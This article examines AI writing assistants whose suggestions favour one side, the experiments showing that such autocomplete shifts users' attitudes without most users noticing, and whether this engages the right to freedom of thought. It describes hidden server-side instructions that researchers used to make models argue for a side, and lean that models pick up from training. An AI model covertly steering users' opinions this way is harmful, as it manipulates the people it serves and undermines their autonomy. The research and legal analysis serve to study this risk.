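# AI writing assistants that shift opinions and the right to freedom of thought

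## How writing assistants work and what the treaties say

AI writing assistants use a language model to complete, draft or rewrite a person's text. They are built into email clients, word processors and chatbots. When the text concerns a public question, an assistant's wording can favour one side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models set up to do this can change people's minds on a range of social issues. International human rights law protects thought without exception. Whether an assistant that favours one side can interfere with freedom of thought is a new legal question, and the answer depends on details of the software as much as on the treaties.

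Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a text editor for the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. It works much like Google's Smart Compose or the predictive text in Microsoft Outlook. Suppose a person is using it to reply to a post on a Reddit-style discussion page that asks whether social media is good for society. She types a few lines against social media and pauses. After 750 milliseconds without a keystroke, the editor sends her text to a server. About a second and a half after she paused, grey letters begin to appear after her own words, one at a time and with small random delays, as if a co-author were typing. They form a sentence in favour of social media, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for it. The instruction does not appear on her screen. She can press the tab key to accept the suggestion word by word, ask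 for a different one, or keep typing.

### How a model continues a sentence

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A suggested sentence takes a few dozen such steps.

The model first gives each candidate token a score. If candidate i has the score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all candidates j. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two words could follow "Social media": "connects" with a score of 2 and "isolates" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses "connects" 73% of the time. At 0.85, the temperature that Jakesch and colleagues used, it does so 76% of the time. If a line added to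 the text raises the score of "connects" to 4, the probability at 0.85 rises to 97%. In either case, the writer sees a fluent sentence but not the probabilities used to produce it.

The 2023 experiment used a version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that today's systems far surpass. Most of these systems still produce text by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next word or word fragment and selecting one. This process has no built-in step for weighing one side of an argument against the other. The probabilities depend on all the text the model receives, including any that the writer cannot see.

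Writing assistants help in three main ways. Inline suggestions propose the next words at the cursor, as in the case above. Older systems offered one to three words at a time, because reading a longer suggestion could take more time than typing it. Larger models made whole sentences worth offering, so suggestions began to supply content as well as save time. In drafting from notes, the writer supplies a request or some bullet points, and the model chooses the arguments, their order and their emphasis. Rewriting starts from a finished text that already takes a position, but the model can still change that position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a student essay on self-driving cars which concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic,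 wrote instead that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

In practice, people mix these forms. Participants in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model for ideas, had it expand their own points, wrote a first paragraph and had it write the rest, asked it to comment on a finished essay, or had it write the whole essay.

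The same paper says that over a billion people use language models each week and that writing is the most common use. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) counts only people who draft and refine text with AI, and puts their number at hundreds of millions. The two figures are compatible, since many of the billion use the models for other tasks. Neither figure shows how much of the text the model wrote. Of the 55 people whom Abdulhai and colleagues gave free access to a model, 28 had it produce less than 40% of their essay, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it generate the essay at all. In some institutions, though, the share of machine text is large. The paper cites an analysis which found that models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

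### Where a lean comes from

A lean is a consistent tendency for an assistant's suggestions or edits to favour one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it. One sentence in favour of social media is no evidence of a lean, because an even-handed model would also produce such sentences about half the time. A lean shows only across many suggestions, so it is fairly easy for researchers to measure but hard for users to notice, since each user sees only a handful.

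A language model learns from its training data, an enormous body of text, which words tend to follow others. Where that text favours a view, the model's output will tend to favour it too. Small audits that Jakesch and colleagues cite found the values in GPT-3's output closer to the dominant values of the United States than to those of other cultures.

Providers then tune the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output. If raters prefer a certain tone or a certain caution on political subjects, the model shifts toward it, even if the provider had no opinion in mind. Tuning does not always reliably instill a chosen view. Jakesch and colleagues tried it for their experiment and dropped it because the tuned models did not produce the intended opinion consistently. However, they were a small team working with a 2022 model, so their attempt provides little evidence of what a large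 provider could do now.

*IssueBench* (2025) tests for political bias in writing assistance. It combines 212 issues from real conversations between users and models, each phrased in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. On a subset of 20 issues, all the tested models leaned in the same direction. A person who distrusts one assistant's slant may therefore find the same slant in another. The test measures the combined effect of training and tuning, so it cannot show which stage of development caused a lean.

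Hidden instructions are a more direct route. In the editor described above, the server added an instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media is good for society, or bad, depending on the group. It then removed the instruction from the model's output. Any provider can do the same, as can a company that builds a product on a provider's model. Ordinary assistants already follow hidden standing instructions, mostly about tone, format and safety. An instruction to favour one side would be delivered the same way, and users would have no more reason to notice it.

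The last influence is the user's own earlier text, which can work against the other three. When participants argued strongly for a view, the model's continuations followed them despite its hidden instruction. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's most recent sentence to counter this. Without such an override, an assistant will probably suggest text that matches a committed writer's existing views. The people most exposed to the model's own slant would then be those who have written little or are undecided.

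The law has to deal with both routes, although they differ in who is responsible. Someone has to write a hidden instruction, but a model may pick up a slant from its training data that even its developers didn't expect. Jakesch and colleagues write that a model "may be opinionated by accident".

### The treaty texts

Three instruments set out the right to freedom of thought. The oldest is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), which the General Assembly proclaimed as a common standard for all nations. A General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, so a Brigham Young University toolkit on religious freedom treats the Declaration as a norm that creates no direct obligations for states. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, however, describes it as now binding on every state because it has become customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently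 do and accept as binding.

That disagreement matters little here because the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) repeats the right in binding form. The Covenant entered into force on 23 March 1976 and had 175 parties in March 2026, according to *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a treaty database entry by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. In Europe, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), commonly called the European Convention on Human Rights, adds a court to which individuals can apply.

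The table lists the provisions on thought and opinion beside those on speech. It distinguishes two ways a state can restrict a right, by limiting it in ordinary times or through derogation, a temporary suspension of treaty duties during a public emergency.

| Provision | Core wording | Limits in ordinary times | Derogation in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 18 | "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion" | Article 29(2) allows limits on all the Declaration's rights | No provision |
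| Covenant, Article 18(1) | The same "right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion", for everyone | None on thought; Article 18(3) allows limits on manifesting a religion or belief | Article 4(2) forbids it |
| Covenant, Article 19(1) | "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference" | None | Missing from the list in Article 4(2) |
| Covenant, Article 19(2), on speech | "Everyone shall have the right to freedom of expression" | Article 19(3) allows them | Possible |
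| European Convention, Article 9 | "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion" | None on thought; Article 9(2) allows limits on manifesting a religion or belief | Missing from the list in Article 15(2) |
| European Convention, Article 10, on speech | "Everyone has the right to freedom of expression" | Article 10(2) allows them | Possible |

The Covenant thus gives the strongest protection. The more famous Declaration has a general limitation clause that makes no exception for thought. Article 18(2) of the Covenant also bars coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. The UN Human Rights Committee, the eighteen experts who monitor the Covenant, explains how it reads these articles in general comments. These do not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and governments give them weight. *General comment No. 22* (1993)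 states that Article 18 covers thoughts "on all matters", so it protects political opinions as much as religious ones, and that it permits no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought. Article 4(2) does not list freedom of opinion among the rights that states may never suspend, but *General comment No. 34* (2011) states that suspending it can never become necessary.

The European Convention is weaker on two points. Article 15(2) does not protect Article 9 from derogation, and the Convention has no separate right to hold opinions. It places that freedom in Article 10 with speech. Article 10's limitation clause on its face covers both, and its wording protects only against interference "by public authority". Article 19(1) of the Covenant has no such words, so a complaint about a private company's software fits it more easily than Article 10. Article 9 remains the better European basis.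 The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), a summary of case law by the Court's staff that does not bind the judges, calls the right to hold a belief and to change it "absolute and unconditional".

### Inner thought and outward speech

Lawyers call the protected inner sphere the forum internum, Latin for "inner forum". *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, describes it as a person's "inner sanctum", where mental faculties develop and operate. Its counterpart, the forum externum, covers what people do with their thoughts in the world, such as speaking, publishing, worshipping and protesting.

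No public interest, emergency or competing right can justify limiting an absolute right such as freedom of thought. Speech can be limited, so a government can defend banning a pamphlet if a law provides for the ban, the ban serves one of the aims in Article 19(3), such as public health or the reputation of others, and it is necessary and proportionate to that aim. If a state required writing assistants to favour vaccination, and this affected only what people wrote, the state could argue that the benefit to public health outweighed the intrusion. It could not rely on that argument if the requirement interfered with what people thought, however many lives it saved.

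Writing is hard to place on either side of this line. Words on a screen look like expression, yet people often work out what they think by writing it down. Shaheed describes thought and expression as a feedback loop in which each develops the other, and points out that international law has never defined "thought". Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, disputes that the European case law separates the two spheres as cleanly as most commentators assume.

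The kind of influence also matters, because people change one another's minds all the time without violating anyone's rights. Persuasion gives a person an argument they can weigh and reject. A nudge makes one choice more convenient but leaves the others open. Manipulation evades or exploits a person's judgment, though its exact legal boundary is disputed. An assistant that favors one view does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Jakesch and colleagues call its effect "latent persuasion." Like a nudge, it makes some views easier to express than others. But a person can see a nudge such as the order of options on a menu, while a language model's preferences may be invisible to users, regulators and even its developers.

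A leaning assistant therefore violates freedom of thought only if its influence reaches the writer's inner thought, not just her text, and is of a forbidden kind rather than the ordinary kind that newspapers, teachers and friends exert every day. When a right can be limited, a court can excuse an interference if there was a good reason for it. A court can't do this with an absolute right, which gives judges a motive to define interference narrowly.

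## Experiments with opinionated autocomplete

Two papers by overlapping teams, from 2023 and 2026, report experiments on whether an AI writing assistant changes what its users think as well as what they write. To test this, the researchers had to measure both users' expressed opinion, the position they take in their text, and their attitude, the position they report in a survey. In both papers, the researchers gave some people an opinionated assistant, deliberately set up to favour one side, and compared them with people who wrote without help.

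Earlier research had mostly examined how writing assistants changed the text people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues cite studies from 2018 onward in which predictive text with a positive or negative slant changed reviews of films and restaurants. Writers who saw positive suggestions wrote more positive reviews. Those studies did not establish whether an assistant could also shift opinions on public issues.

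### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues built their text editor, with its grey suggestions and hidden instructions, to test whether an opinionated writing assistant shifts its users' opinions. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They chose this question because people have mixed views on it and are still willing to deliberate. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group with no assistant, 508 to a group whose assistant was instructed to argue that social media is good, and 491 to a group whose assistant was instructed to argue that it is bad.

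The instructions mostly worked. Judges rated 86% of the full sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended side. The share fell to 62% when the participant had begun a sentence and the model only finished it.

The researchers had 500 other people label the 9,223 sentences in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When several people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In the control group, 38% of sentences called social media bad and 28% called it good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that normally compares odds rather than percentages. If they are odds ratios, the first would raise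 the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, a large increase but less than double.

According to the logs, most participants did not accept suggestions just to finish sooner, even though they were paid $1.50 however carefully they wrote. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, wrote about 25% together with the model and accepted 11.5% from the model unchanged. About one in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post.

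The researchers scored each sentence from -1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society). Each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 toward the view it favored, but the shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. This suggests that convenience explains some of the effect on the text, but not all of it. However, participants chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have held firmer views to begin with.

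After the writing task, participants took a survey whose central question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, 33% said no and the rest were undecided. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the opposite direction. These opposite shifts are useful evidence because the control group had no assistant. If simply writing with an assistant had changed how people felt about technology, both assistant groups would have moved in the same direction.

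### What an effect of 0.2 means for 100 users

Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, which makes results on different scales comparable:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. For the posts, dividing the difference of 0.29 by the standard deviation of 0.58 gives a d of 0.5. For attitudes, d was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. By the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), the effect on the posts was medium and the effect on attitudes was small, though Jakesch and colleagues call the effect on the posts large.

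A small d can still mean that a fair number of people answered differently. If "good" scores 1, undecided 0 and "not good" -1, the control group's average is 0.02 and its standard deviation about 0.82, so a d of 0.22 corresponds to a rise of about 0.18 in the average. Among 100 users, that is a total of 18 points. Ten more "good" answers account for ten of those points, and about eight fewer "not good" answers account for the rest. If nobody moved away from the assistant's side, between 10 and 18 of the 100 users gave a different answer because of it, and more than 80 answered as they would have anyway. The exact number depends on how many jumped straight from "not good" to "good".

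Nobody can tell which users those 10 to 18 were. If two groups have bell-shaped distributions of scores that differ by a d of 0.2, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. An effect of this size shows up reliably only in large groups.

### Who noticed the lean

Few participants realised that the assistant's suggestions favoured one side. When Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable", only 10% of the people who shared the view the model promoted noticed an imbalance. Among people who disagreed with that view, 30% noticed, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. About 20% of this second group thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with the view.

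Among participants who shared the assistant's view, 84% considered it knowledgeable. Only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable.

The 10% and 30% figures are less exact than they look. The researchers did not ask for participants' views before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistant had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people whose views the model had changed probably misremembered having always agreed with it, which would put them in the wrong group. Participants who called the suggestions balanced were also not always wrong, because more than a third of the model's completions of half-written sentences did not take the intended side.

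### Five topics and a measured starting point

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 paper worked on it with two new colleagues. It reports two online experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that fixed several weaknesses of the earlier design. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) is the fullest press account.

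In the first experiment, 1,485 people each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others used a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The survey afterwards mixed the question on testing with questions on unrelated subjects to make its purpose harder to guess.

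On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the opinionated assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on average, than the control group. Many patterns could produce that average. For example, half of the users might have moved one step each, or one in eight might have crossed the whole scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the shift would correspond to a d of roughly 0.4, about twice the effect on attitudes in 2023.

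Autocomplete moved attitudes more than reading the arguments in a list did, which suggests that the assistant did more than tell people about good arguments they had not heard before. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar result from a large set of experiments with British adults. Conversation with a model was more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and by 52% for GPT-4.5. However, a list appears once, before the writing starts, while autocomplete suggestions keep coming for as long as the person types. Longer or better-timed exposure to the same arguments could therefore explain some of the difference between autocomplete and the list.

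About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words. According to Dolan, attitudes shifted among these people too. Williams-Ceci's remark, which Dolan quotes, is more careful: attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the researchers found a shift in this group on its own, or only that the overall average moved with these people included. Only the first reading shows that exposure is enough to shift attitudes. If it is right, the finding is stronger than it seems, because people who disagreed with the model in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. A group that accepted nothing would therefore contain more opponents than average, and the researchers would be less likely to find it leaning toward the model's side.

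In the second experiment, the researchers filled the largest gap in the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's attitudes before and after. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the model finished the sentence with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

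Attitudes again moved from their starting points toward the assistant's side, while those in the control group did not. Because attitudes were also measured before the task, it is much less likely that the result arose from random assignment putting more supporters in one group. The choice of topics also matters because it included the death penalty, on which many Americans have made up their minds. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately picked a milder question and conceded that their result might not extend to entrenched opinions.

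Most participants again did not notice that the suggestions were biased. About three-quarters of those with AI support called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most participants rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### Why the warnings failed

Since so few people had noticed the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would help. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

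That result conflicts with newer evidence on chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model set up to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for gave no significant extra protection.

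The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference. Science News compares the failed warning to the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", while Naaman describes telling people outright that the AI was biased. A notice about mistakes gives readers little reason to look for bias. Orchinik and Rand instead told people about a motive to persuade, and past research links awareness of such a motive to resistance.

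Chance is another possibility. If the researchers divided their 1,097 participants evenly among a control group, an unwarned group, a warned group and a debriefed group, each had about 275 people. A simple comparison of two groups of that size would miss a real drop in effect size from d = 0.4 to 0.2 about a third of the time. The baselines make a miss less likely, and chance is a less likely explanation when the warning and the debriefing both failed, but a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Williams-Ceci's most cautious wording, as quoted by Dolan, is that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence, which is easier to defend than "nothing helped".

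Whether a warning works probably depends most on the setting. When a chatbot argues against a person's view, she can see that it is doing so, and with a warning she knows how to treat it. An inline suggestion appears in the middle of her own sentence, often in the first person, and she has to judge it while deciding what to write next. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings would have to appear beside the biased suggestions as the person writes.

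Knowing that an AI is biased may not protect people much from its influence, even in a chat. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Of those given a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, but they moved toward its position about as much as those who did not. The sample was small for this comparison, and the researchers warn that they might have missed a protective effect. Recognising a bias during a conversation is also different from being told about it beforehand.

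### Doubts about the design

People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants. Jakesch and colleagues reply that only about 14% of their participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and that participants who had not noticed the assistant's bias could hardly follow it to please anybody. The second point is stronger, because 14 people in every 100 would be enough to produce 10 extra answers of the kind the researchers wanted if most of them tried to please. It is unlikely that so many did, and the data are public, so other researchers can check how the participants' guesses relate to their answers. The unrelated questions in the 2026 survey and the weeks between baseline and task further weaken this explanation.

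The participants were also not typical of the public. In the 2023 sample, six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. This does not undermine the comparison between groups, because assignment to an assistant was random, but it limits what readers can infer about other populations. Participants had little at stake in writing five sentences for $1.50, while a person drafting a letter to her member of parliament may think harder about every suggestion, or may be in more of a hurry.

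The most serious gap in the evidence is how long the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues asked about attitudes within minutes of the writing task, and according to Dolan, the 2026 paper also covers only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues make two plausible claims about the shift without measurements to support either. In their discussion of research ethics, they call the shift they caused "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that a single session understates the influence of assistants that people use every day.

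The closest available figure for how long the effect lasts comes from research on chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect of autocomplete faded at the same rate, the 10 extra "good" answers per 100 users would shrink to about four after a month. It might fade faster, because people remember a debate better than a suggestion they barely noticed, but regular use might renew it before it fades.

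### Weaker leans and other topics

The 2023 assistant was far more one-sided than most commercial products are likely to be. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to learn what such a system could do, including if someone deliberately abused it. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a mild, accidental bias in one short session.

Two studies of gender bias give some idea of the difference, although they measured only text. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) examined 231 students who wrote reviews of business cases in German, most with suggestions from one of several models. No one had instructed the models to be sexist, so any bias in the suggestions was the models' own. It did not carry over into the students' reviews. However, the five groups averaged fewer than 50 students each, and a business review offers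 few occasions to express a view about gender.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, found the opposite when they deliberately biased an assistant. They asked 123 students to write career plans for pairs of fictional people who differed only in gender. Some students wrote alone, some used a neutral assistant and some used one instructed to favour gender stereotypes. Students with the biased assistant suggested more stereotypical occupations and described the women as having less initiative and control over their careers. Their writing about the men hardly changed. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the two results fit the idea that a strong, deliberate bias is more likely to affect people's writing than a faint one. Fisher and colleagues had already described the research on autocomplete as mixed, citing both the German null result and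 the 2023 experiment.

No independent team appears to have repeated either of the main experiments exactly. *Reactive Writers* follows the writing process in detail, but it is not a replication, because its 1,291 writing sessions come from the logs of the 2023 experiment and only its 19 interviews are new.

The nearest independent follow-up is *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan. The researchers built an autocomplete system that helps people write stories about their own lives under a possible future. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the treatment group imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, the treatment group imagined an attack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The researchers told participants the general scenario in advance,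 so the influence was far more open than in the earlier experiments. They also used a stricter control than the 2023 team, because one comparison group used the same AI software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Support for science funding rose by 0.10 standard deviations compared with that group, too little to distinguish from zero. Support for satellite security rose by 0.67, more than any effect on attitudes in the 2023 experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the gap arose because people had more settled opinions on science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the system raised support by 0.21 standard deviations, while among the others the effect was close to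 zero. However, the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and they changed their survey questions between the two experiments. The personalised opening scene, which every participant read before any suggestion appeared, may also have caused much of the change in opinion.

If the explanation is right, opinionated assistants influence people most on subjects they have not yet thought much about. That would make the shift on the death penalty in the 2026 paper somewhat surprising. It may have occurred because an assistant that argues openly for a position influences people more than one that helps tell a story. Ashkinaze and colleagues had told their system to avoid preaching and to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer.

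Participants in the Michigan experiments accepted 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions they saw, or about 17%, and the amount of AI text a person accepted had no relation to their attitude afterwards. This fits the 2026 report of a shift among people who accepted nothing. Jakesch and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong influence on people who accepted suggestions often. But people who already agreed with the model also accepted more of its text, so that pattern does not show that accepting suggestions changed anyone's mind.

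## How suggestions change a writer's thinking

An explanation of these shifts has to start when a suggestion appears on a writer's screen, before she accepts anything. Advait Bhat and colleagues studied that moment for *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people from the United States and Britain write about social media with an opinionated assistant, and interviewed each one straight afterwards. In the interviews they replayed the session, paused it at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion, and asked what the writer had been thinking. They then looked for signs of the same behaviour in the logs of the 2023 experiment.

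In classic psychological models of writing, a writer reads the question, recalls what she knows or has experienced, turns it into sentences and checks them. Participants who saw inline suggestions often reversed this order, first judging a ready-made sentence and then searching their memories for something to add to it. The researchers call this reactive writing and divide it into three steps: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalisation.

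### One writer's session

One participant, P7, described all three steps. P7 wanted to write that social media helps people with particular interests find one another, with hobbies and philosophical debates as examples. As P7 started typing, the assistant began offering full sentences "along the lines of what I was thinking", and P7's attention moved from the examples to the suggestions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused, which is also when people plan their next sentence. P6, a trained writer, complained of the same interruption: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

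P7 then accepted sentences that "didn't contradict what I was going to say", even though P7 would not have written them that way. P7 also rejected one, preferring to make the point in personal terms. Other participants gave similar reasons for accepting text. P4 found it easier to read a sentence and decide whether to agree than to come up with one, and P10 thought of the suggestions as "more like a default".

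In the third step, P7 adapted the accepted text. One suggestion read "overall, social media is good for society". P7 was unsure that the positives outweighed the negatives and deleted the word "overall". The researchers treat this as a move to a more qualified position, but the remaining words are, if anything, more definite than the original and don't express P7's doubt. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic, so they added how social media connects people around the world and why they believed it. They supported this with a personal experience, which became evidence for a sentence that the model had written.

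Asked whether the AI had influenced the text, P7 said no, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

P7 already leaned towards the assistant's view, so the session shows a change in emphasis more than in position. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Suggestions that a writer rejected could also influence the text. P5, who disliked social media, wrote rebuttals to the assistant's favourable suggestions, so the text stayed critical but took some of its subjects from the assistant.

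Interviews like these can show that a process occurs, but not how often. People were also explaining their behaviour after the fact, and one standard question, "What did this suggestion make you think?", assumes that the suggestion made them think something.

### Measurements from 1,291 sessions

People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They spent 248 to 250 seconds on the essay, compared with 269 seconds for people who wrote alone. The median user accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay and saved about 10% of the writing time.

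Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session. People also pause when writing without an assistant, so the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the control group's sessions and found that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. They conclude that users spent at least the difference, nearly 40 seconds, evaluating what the model had written. Users may have spent some of that time waiting for a suggestion to finish appearing or accepting its words, but they were still looking at the assistant's sentence instead of composing their own.

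The researchers next used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction" and "global connectivity". With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Passages on the topic that people had typed themselves made up 7.5% of their text. Across all topics and both assistants, a simple linear model described the relationship:

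topic's share of the essays = constant + 0.64 × topic's share of the suggestions

The model accounted for 85% of the variation in how much of the essays each topic took up. When the researchers counted only the words people had written themselves, the slope fell to 0.24 and the model accounted for 51%.

| Relationship | All text | Words people wrote themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of the suggestions is 10 percentage points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
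| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Change in the odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of people who see no suggestion about privacy write about it anyway (an invented figure), odds 3.97 times as high would mean that 50% write about it, and odds 1.65 times as high would mean that 29% do.

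Treating these correlations as the effect of the suggestions would overstate that effect. Suggestions follow the writer's own text, so a person who has begun to write about addiction will get more suggestions about it. A popular topic can also appear in both the suggestions and the writer's text without any influence. *Reactive Writers* describes the work as "not strictly causal".

Comparing the groups provides firmer evidence because participants were assigned to them at random. Those with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, who wrote alone. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower range of topics than the control group. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, though it remains unclear how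 much they caused the pattern in the words people wrote themselves.

### Why writers felt in control

Participants felt in control because they could reject, edit or delete any suggestion. One participant, P2, noticed drifting from a neutral position and was "fine with it" because they could always remove the text.

This belief was correct but incomplete, because the writers could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. A writer who accepts any argument she considers true might find five arguments for social media and five against it true. If the assistant suggests only the five against, her essay will be critical, even though she has judged every sentence freely and accurately. The researchers compare this to agenda-setting, the influence of news organisations on which issues the public considers important. A newspaper can have that influence without changing any reader's view on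 the issues.

Writers also loosened their control as they came to trust the assistant. P1 and P2 read the first few suggestions in full but later began accepting them without reading to the end. By contrast, the three participants who experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion found that its opinions, originality or style did not suit them. A mismatch seems to alert writers to the influence, and those whose views and style fit the suggestions don't get that warning.

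Other research on control is mixed. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), most participants felt the writing was theirs because they could bring in their own ideas, request suggestions when they wanted them and choose whether to accept them. A few felt they lost some control when they "just kept asking for suggestions", often because they had run out of ideas. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites less reassuring findings, including that autocomplete could threaten users' autonomy and that longer completions made writers less satisfied by undermining their independence. The findings may differ partly because suggestions that writers request do not interrupt them, as unrequested ones can.

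### Rival explanations of the change in attitude

Reactive writing helps explain why writers include an assistant's ideas in their essays. It does not by itself explain why they answer a survey differently afterwards, because the researchers compared the suggestions with the essays, not with the writers' attitudes. The psychological mechanism is not established. Jakesch and colleagues say they cannot identify it, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments "were not designed to pinpoint a specific cognitive mechanism". There are five main candidates, and different experiments could distinguish between them.

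| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| New information: the suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered | Only unfamiliar arguments shift attitudes | Ask people weeks ahead which arguments they know, then suggest only familiar arguments to one group and only new ones to another |
| Deference: fluent text seems to come from an expert | The shift grows with the expertise people see in the assistant | Give two groups identical suggestions, but describe the source as a specialist system to one and as an error-prone one to the other |
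| Self-perception: people infer what they think from what they have written | The shift depends on seeing the text as one's own, and is largest when prior views are weak | After the essay, tell a random half of the writers that most of the wording came from the assistant |
| Cognitive dissonance: writing against one's own view causes discomfort, and changing the view relieves it | People who wrote against their view shift, and discomfort drives the change | Tell half of the writers that the flickering text makes people tense, which gives them another explanation for their discomfort |
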